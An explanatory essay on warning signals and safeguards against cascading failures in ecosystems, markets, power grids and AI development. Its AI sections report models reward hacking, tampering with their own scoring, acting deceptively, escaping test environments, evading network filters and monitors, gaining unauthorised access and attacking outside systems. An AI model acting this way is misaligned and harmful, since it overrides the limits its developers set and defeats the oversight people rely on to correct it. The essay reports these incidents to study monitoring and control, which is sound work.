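Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) suggested that such warning signs may be common to many systems, including ecosystems, financial markets and the climate.

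Let x(t) be the distance of a system from its usual state at time t. In a simple model,

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise,

where a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step, and the noise is a new random disturbance with variance s². In the long run, the variance V of x must equal a²V + s², so

V = s²/(1 − a²).

As a rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the variance rises from 1.3s² to about 10s², and the time the system takes to lose half of a disturbance rises from one step to about 14. An overseer could notice both changes without knowing what caused them.

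The best experimental evidence comes from *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), in which ecologists gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing, but the change was already under way by then, and the ecologists knew which lake to watch.

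Historical records are harder to interpret. *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) reports slowing before eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate, and Lenton (2011) notes similar findings in climate model output. But anyone who studies only systems that collapsed will find some false signals. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed this in 2012 with simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point. Some collapsed by chance, and those runs tended to show the usual warning signs.

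Even a fairly accurate signal can produce mostly false alarms, because few systems are near a tipping point at any one time. Suppose 5 out of 100 lakes are near one, and the signal appears in 80 per cent of those lakes and 10 per cent of the others. It would produce 13 or 14 alarms, only 4 of them genuine.

Variance can also rise because the disturbances have grown. The correlation between successive measurements is a better guide, since in this model it equals *a* however large the disturbances are. But an estimate from 100 measurements is typically off by almost 0.1 when *a* is 0.5, so an overseer could easily miss a rise to 0.6.

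Some transitions also happen without this signal. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen (2010) found no slowing before the sudden warmings of the last ice age, and concluded that random fluctuations had pushed the climate from one state to another. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) found that stock prices became more variable before major crashes but showed no critical slowing down. Cascades can also start without any slowing beforehand. Helbing points out that one large shock can set off a cascade in a system that recovers well from small ones, as can several small failures that happen to coincide.

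AI developers have so far relied on simpler warning signs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company noticed a model in training writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. The company took this as a sign of reward hacking, discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. Researchers could test for critical slowing down in a group of AI agents by planting a false message and timing how long the group takes to discard it. The test would help only if the group fails by drifting towards a tipping point, and nobody has established that it does.

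### Halts that calm and halts that alarm

US stock exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. A halt, like the five-second pause in the flash crash of 2010, gives buyers time to arrive and traders time to check what has happened. China introduced a similar "circuit breaker" in January 2016 and withdrew it within a week.

| | United States, March 2020 | China, January 2016 |
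|---|---|---|
| First halt | 15 minutes, after a fall of 7 per cent | 15 minutes, after a fall of 5 per cent |
| Next threshold | Another 15 minutes at 13 per cent | Market closes for the day at 7 per cent |
| Final threshold | Market closes for the day at 20 per cent | None |
| What happened | Prices reached the first threshold on four days and never the second | Prices reached both thresholds on 4 and 7 January |

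The American halts did not stop prices from falling. On 16 March 2020 the S&P 500 index closed 12 per cent down, well below the level that had triggered the halt. But trading resumed on schedule each time. A working group of exchanges and investment firms later reported that the halts had worked as intended and found little sign that traders had rushed to sell before them.

In China, prices reached the second threshold about six minutes after trading resumed on 4 January, and about two minutes after it resumed on 7 January. Many observers blamed the "magnet effect", in which traders who fear that the market will close hurry to sell. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and three other economists use a model to show how this effect makes a halt more likely as prices approach the threshold.

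The gap between thresholds matters even without panic. Suppose prices move at random after the first halt, and the change by the end of the day has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The chance that prices fall another 2 points at some time that day, the gap in China, is about 32 per cent. The chance that they fall another 6 points, the gap in the United States, is about 0.3 per cent. Chinese traders thus had much more reason than American traders to expect a second halt.

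The breaker was probably not the only cause of the selling. A ban on sales by large shareholders was due to end on 8 January, and after the breaker was removed, Chinese shares lost roughly another tenth of their value by the end of the month.

An automatic halt also has to work when it is needed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* describes an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, in which a model in training got around network filters and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic "kill switch" failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it manually.

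OpenAI has since built a control system that it says can stop research workloads from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. The system is part of the shared computing system, so it does not depend on each research team building its own off switch. A person or an automated system still has to decide to give the command, and before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff had seen an alert about the agents' message board but let the test continue.

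Anthropic's new safeguard makes that decision automatically. If a model tries to break out of a test environment, a program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. In training, Anthropic uses a modified version meant to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. Traders who sell early and models that learn to evade a monitor are both adapting to a safeguard, and this can make the safeguard less effective or even harmful.

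### Separation, diversity and caps

Power grids are a good test of separation because engineers can compare its benefits with its drawbacks. In November 2006, a German operator switched off a line to let a ship pass, and the resulting cascade of failures split Europe's main grid into three separate parts. The western part was short of about 9 gigawatts, so automatic devices cut off more than 15 million households to keep the rest supplied. Operators reconnected the three parts in less than 40 minutes. Without the split and the automatic cuts, the failure might have spread much further.

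Separation does not always protect the part that is cut off. When the Iberian grid's links to France disconnected in April 2025, it had already lost too much generation and collapsed within seconds, although the rest of Europe kept its power. Texas has long kept its grid largely separate from its neighbours' grids, so it could import little electricity when a cold spell disabled many of its power stations and gas supplies in February 2021. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Neighbouring grids with stronger links to other regions had much shorter outages.

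Separate grids also need more spare capacity. Suppose four regions have independent, unexpected shortages, each with a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt, and each region keeps three times that amount in reserve, for a total of 12 gigawatts. If they connect their grids, the standard deviation of their combined shortage is 2 gigawatts, so a reserve of 6 gigawatts gives the same protection. Engineers can keep much of this benefit by connecting grids in normal times and separating them in an emergency, provided each separated grid can balance its own supply and demand.

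Some links appear only during an emergency. Carhart and colleagues report that when Superstorm Sandy hit the United States in 2012, power cuts made it harder to remove floodwater, and fuel shortages made it harder to restore the power. Separating the electricity grid from other grids would not have removed these links.

Diversity helps when separated parts share a weakness. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The fault did not spread from one computer to another, so separating them would have made no difference. Computers running other operating systems were unaffected, but a company that uses several systems has to pay people to maintain them all.

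Components from different makers may still fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions were generally reliable, but in a million tests, two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than if their errors had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of tests, two AI models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A bank that checks one company's model with another's therefore gets less protection than it might expect.

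Kolt and colleagues think AI systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks. After the September incident, OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the live internet. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that AI agents the company used to test its defences escaped their isolated environments and found ways to communicate across the boundaries. OpenAI says it then repaired the weaknesses. Separation also has a drawback here, because the model in the September incident was being trained to search, and a model without internet access cannot practise on live websites.

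Caps limit how much of something can happen at once. Helbing notes that traffic systems tend to break down just after they reach maximum efficiency, so operators need to keep them below full capacity. Minnesota tested this in 2000 by switching off about 430 traffic lights that limit how quickly cars join motorways around Minneapolis and St Paul. The motorways then carried about 9 per cent less traffic, and crashes rose by about 26 per cent. The lights had made the motorways more efficient, although drivers had to queue to join them. A cap on how many actions an AI agent can take per minute would give people more time to respond, but it would also slow harmless work.

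### Releasing in stages and learning from incidents

A staged release exposes few people to a new product at first. Suppose an AI model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations and a full release would lead to a million conversations a day. If the developer releases it to 1 per cent of users for three days, the model will give about three dangerous answers, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. A full release over the same three days would produce about 300. A staged release helps only if somebody notices the dangerous answers and can stop the full release. CrowdStrike sent its faulty update to all its customers at once, and later began releasing such updates in stages.

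A small release is a poor test of how agents affect one another. If a developer releases 1 per cent of the planned number of agents, they form about one in 10,000 of the pairs possible in the full release. The trial may also have too few agents to reach a threshold, just as half the critical number of people would not have made the Millennium Bridge sway strongly.

Staging also fails if the first stage is not contained. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so delaying public release would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The company depends most on isolation and monitoring in the research stage, when it knows least about how the model will behave.

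Incident reports can reveal a hazard before it causes a disaster, but only if they reach the right people in time. After two Japanese airliners nearly collided in January 2001, investigators recommended that pilots always follow their collision-avoidance unit when its instructions conflict with a controller's. They published the recommendation in July 2002, days after the same kind of conflict had led to the collision over Überlingen.

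AI companies have also been slow to report incidents. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that its AI agents had accessed non-public files. In September 2026 the company introduced a framework for disclosing misalignment more quickly, even before it has fully solved the problem. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can ask for an investigation and a public report, but technical staff decide whether to publish one.

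In October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. The agencies ask companies to report near misses as well as failures to the government, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also recommend a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails, because an overseer who cannot see what the agents are doing cannot tell whether they are behaving safely.

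### What the developers changed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after the summer's incidents. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The September incident led to a second pause, which lasted 11 days. OpenAI also cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead without asking permission, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter article *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

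Anthropic reported in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Its monitoring had mostly not covered tests run by other organisations, and it had generally reviewed only a sample of the records from its own tests, after they ended. It now asks outside testers to monitor models continuously and to check beforehand that every task can be solved. Checking the tasks might have helped at OpenAI, where impossible tasks dominated the agents' discussions before the Hugging Face attack.

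Anthropic also looked for the cause in training. It trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, the new model attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is evidence that flawed training tasks can produce dangerous behaviour, although it comes from the company's own tests. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April and found problems in over 10 per cent of them. Some flawed tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

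In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The proposed contents include tamper-proof records of what agents did and a monitor that can pause a run automatically (*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, The Indian Express). OpenAI's guidelines do not cover how companies use or release a model after training.

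A safety case requires the developer to show that a system is safe, rather than requiring others to show that it is dangerous. But a developer who already believes the system is safe may write a poor safety case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, largely because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that emergent complexity makes them harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

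### What outsiders could check

Outsiders had gained more access to both companies by late November 2026, but they still had to take the companies' word for much. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says that the six researchers cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model design. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few agreed categories. They can say publicly whether they think the removal was justified.

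OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher, Sydney Von Arx, who says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a further limit on Apollo, which cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

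| Company's claim | What outsiders could check by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Anyone could see that it was not on sale, but the reasons came from OpenAI |
| OpenAI repaired weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research had found in its systems | The two groups had not verified the repairs when they published in October |
| OpenAI can stop research workloads within 35 seconds | OpenAI had published the figure, but no outside test of it had appeared |
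| Anthropic improved its training tasks | The figures were Anthropic's own; METR's team may be able to check them |

The second row matters because one of those weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An assessor who relied on the monitors' records would have missed those actions.

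Payment may also affect an assessor's independence. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

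The OpenAI assessments described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* cover the company's own models, training and safeguards. They do not cover what happens when its agents interact with those of other companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could make someone responsible for assessing these interactions.
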